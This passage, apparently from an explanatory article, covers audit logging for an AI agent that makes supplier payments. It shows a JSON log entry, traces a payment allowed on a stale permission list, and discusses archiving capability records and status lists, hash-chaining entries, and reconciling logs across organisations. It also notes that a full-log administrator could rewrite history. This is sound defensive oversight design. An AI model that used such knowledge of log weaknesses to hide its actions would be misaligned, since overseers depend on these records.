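  "request": {"payee": "supplier-31", "eur": 420},
  "grant": "2026-11-20-a",
  "capability_part": "hash 51d0...",
  "supplier_list": "hash 2b7c...",
  "status_list_signed": "2026-11-20T10:58:00Z",
  "spent_before": 750,
  "policy_version": 14,
  "decision": "allow",
  "task": "invoices-november",
  "previous_entry": "hash a90e..."
}
```

The payment system was using a list from 10:58, before finance withdrew the permission, and wasn't due to fetch another until 11:13. It followed its rules, but the list was out of date. The log therefore has to record both the decision and the information it was based on.

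Much of this entry follows the Coalition for Secure AI's advice to log the agent, the person it acts for, the action, the decision and its reason, the permission used, the policy version, any attestation, and an identifier that links related events. The Coalition also lists questions a firm should be able to answer from its logs, such as which agents were active in a given period and what permissions they had. None of them covers what capabilities the agent's record listed. To be able to look that up, the firm has to archive every version of the capability part, along with the test reports and credentials it refers to. A hash in the log proves that an archived file is the right one, but nobody can reconstruct a lost file from its hash. The firm should also record the model name that the provider returned with each answer, although this won't reveal a change made to the model under the same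 name.

The status lists need archiving too. Looker and colleagues' draft lets a server answer requests for the list as it stood at an earlier time, but they recommend against this unless there is a strong reason, because it would let others trace when an issuer suspended somebody's credential. The payment system can avoid such requests by saving the lists it used. Saving one every 15 minutes produces 32 lists in an eight-hour day, or about half a megabyte before compression. Looker and colleagues advise verifiers to delete lists they no longer need, so the firm should set a retention period and restrict access to the archive.

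The `previous_entry` line contains a hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. An administrator who controls the whole log could still rewrite all of it. If the firm sends the latest hash to the bank each evening, the bank can detect any later change to that day's entries.

Logs kept by different organisations may be inconsistent. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard that makes them consistent, and Subramanian and Sengupta point out that agents working in parallel produce several sequences of events rather than one. The firm and the bank should at least record the same grant number and task identifier for each payment. They should keep these records after the firm deletes the agent's account, since a supplier may dispute a payment long afterwards.
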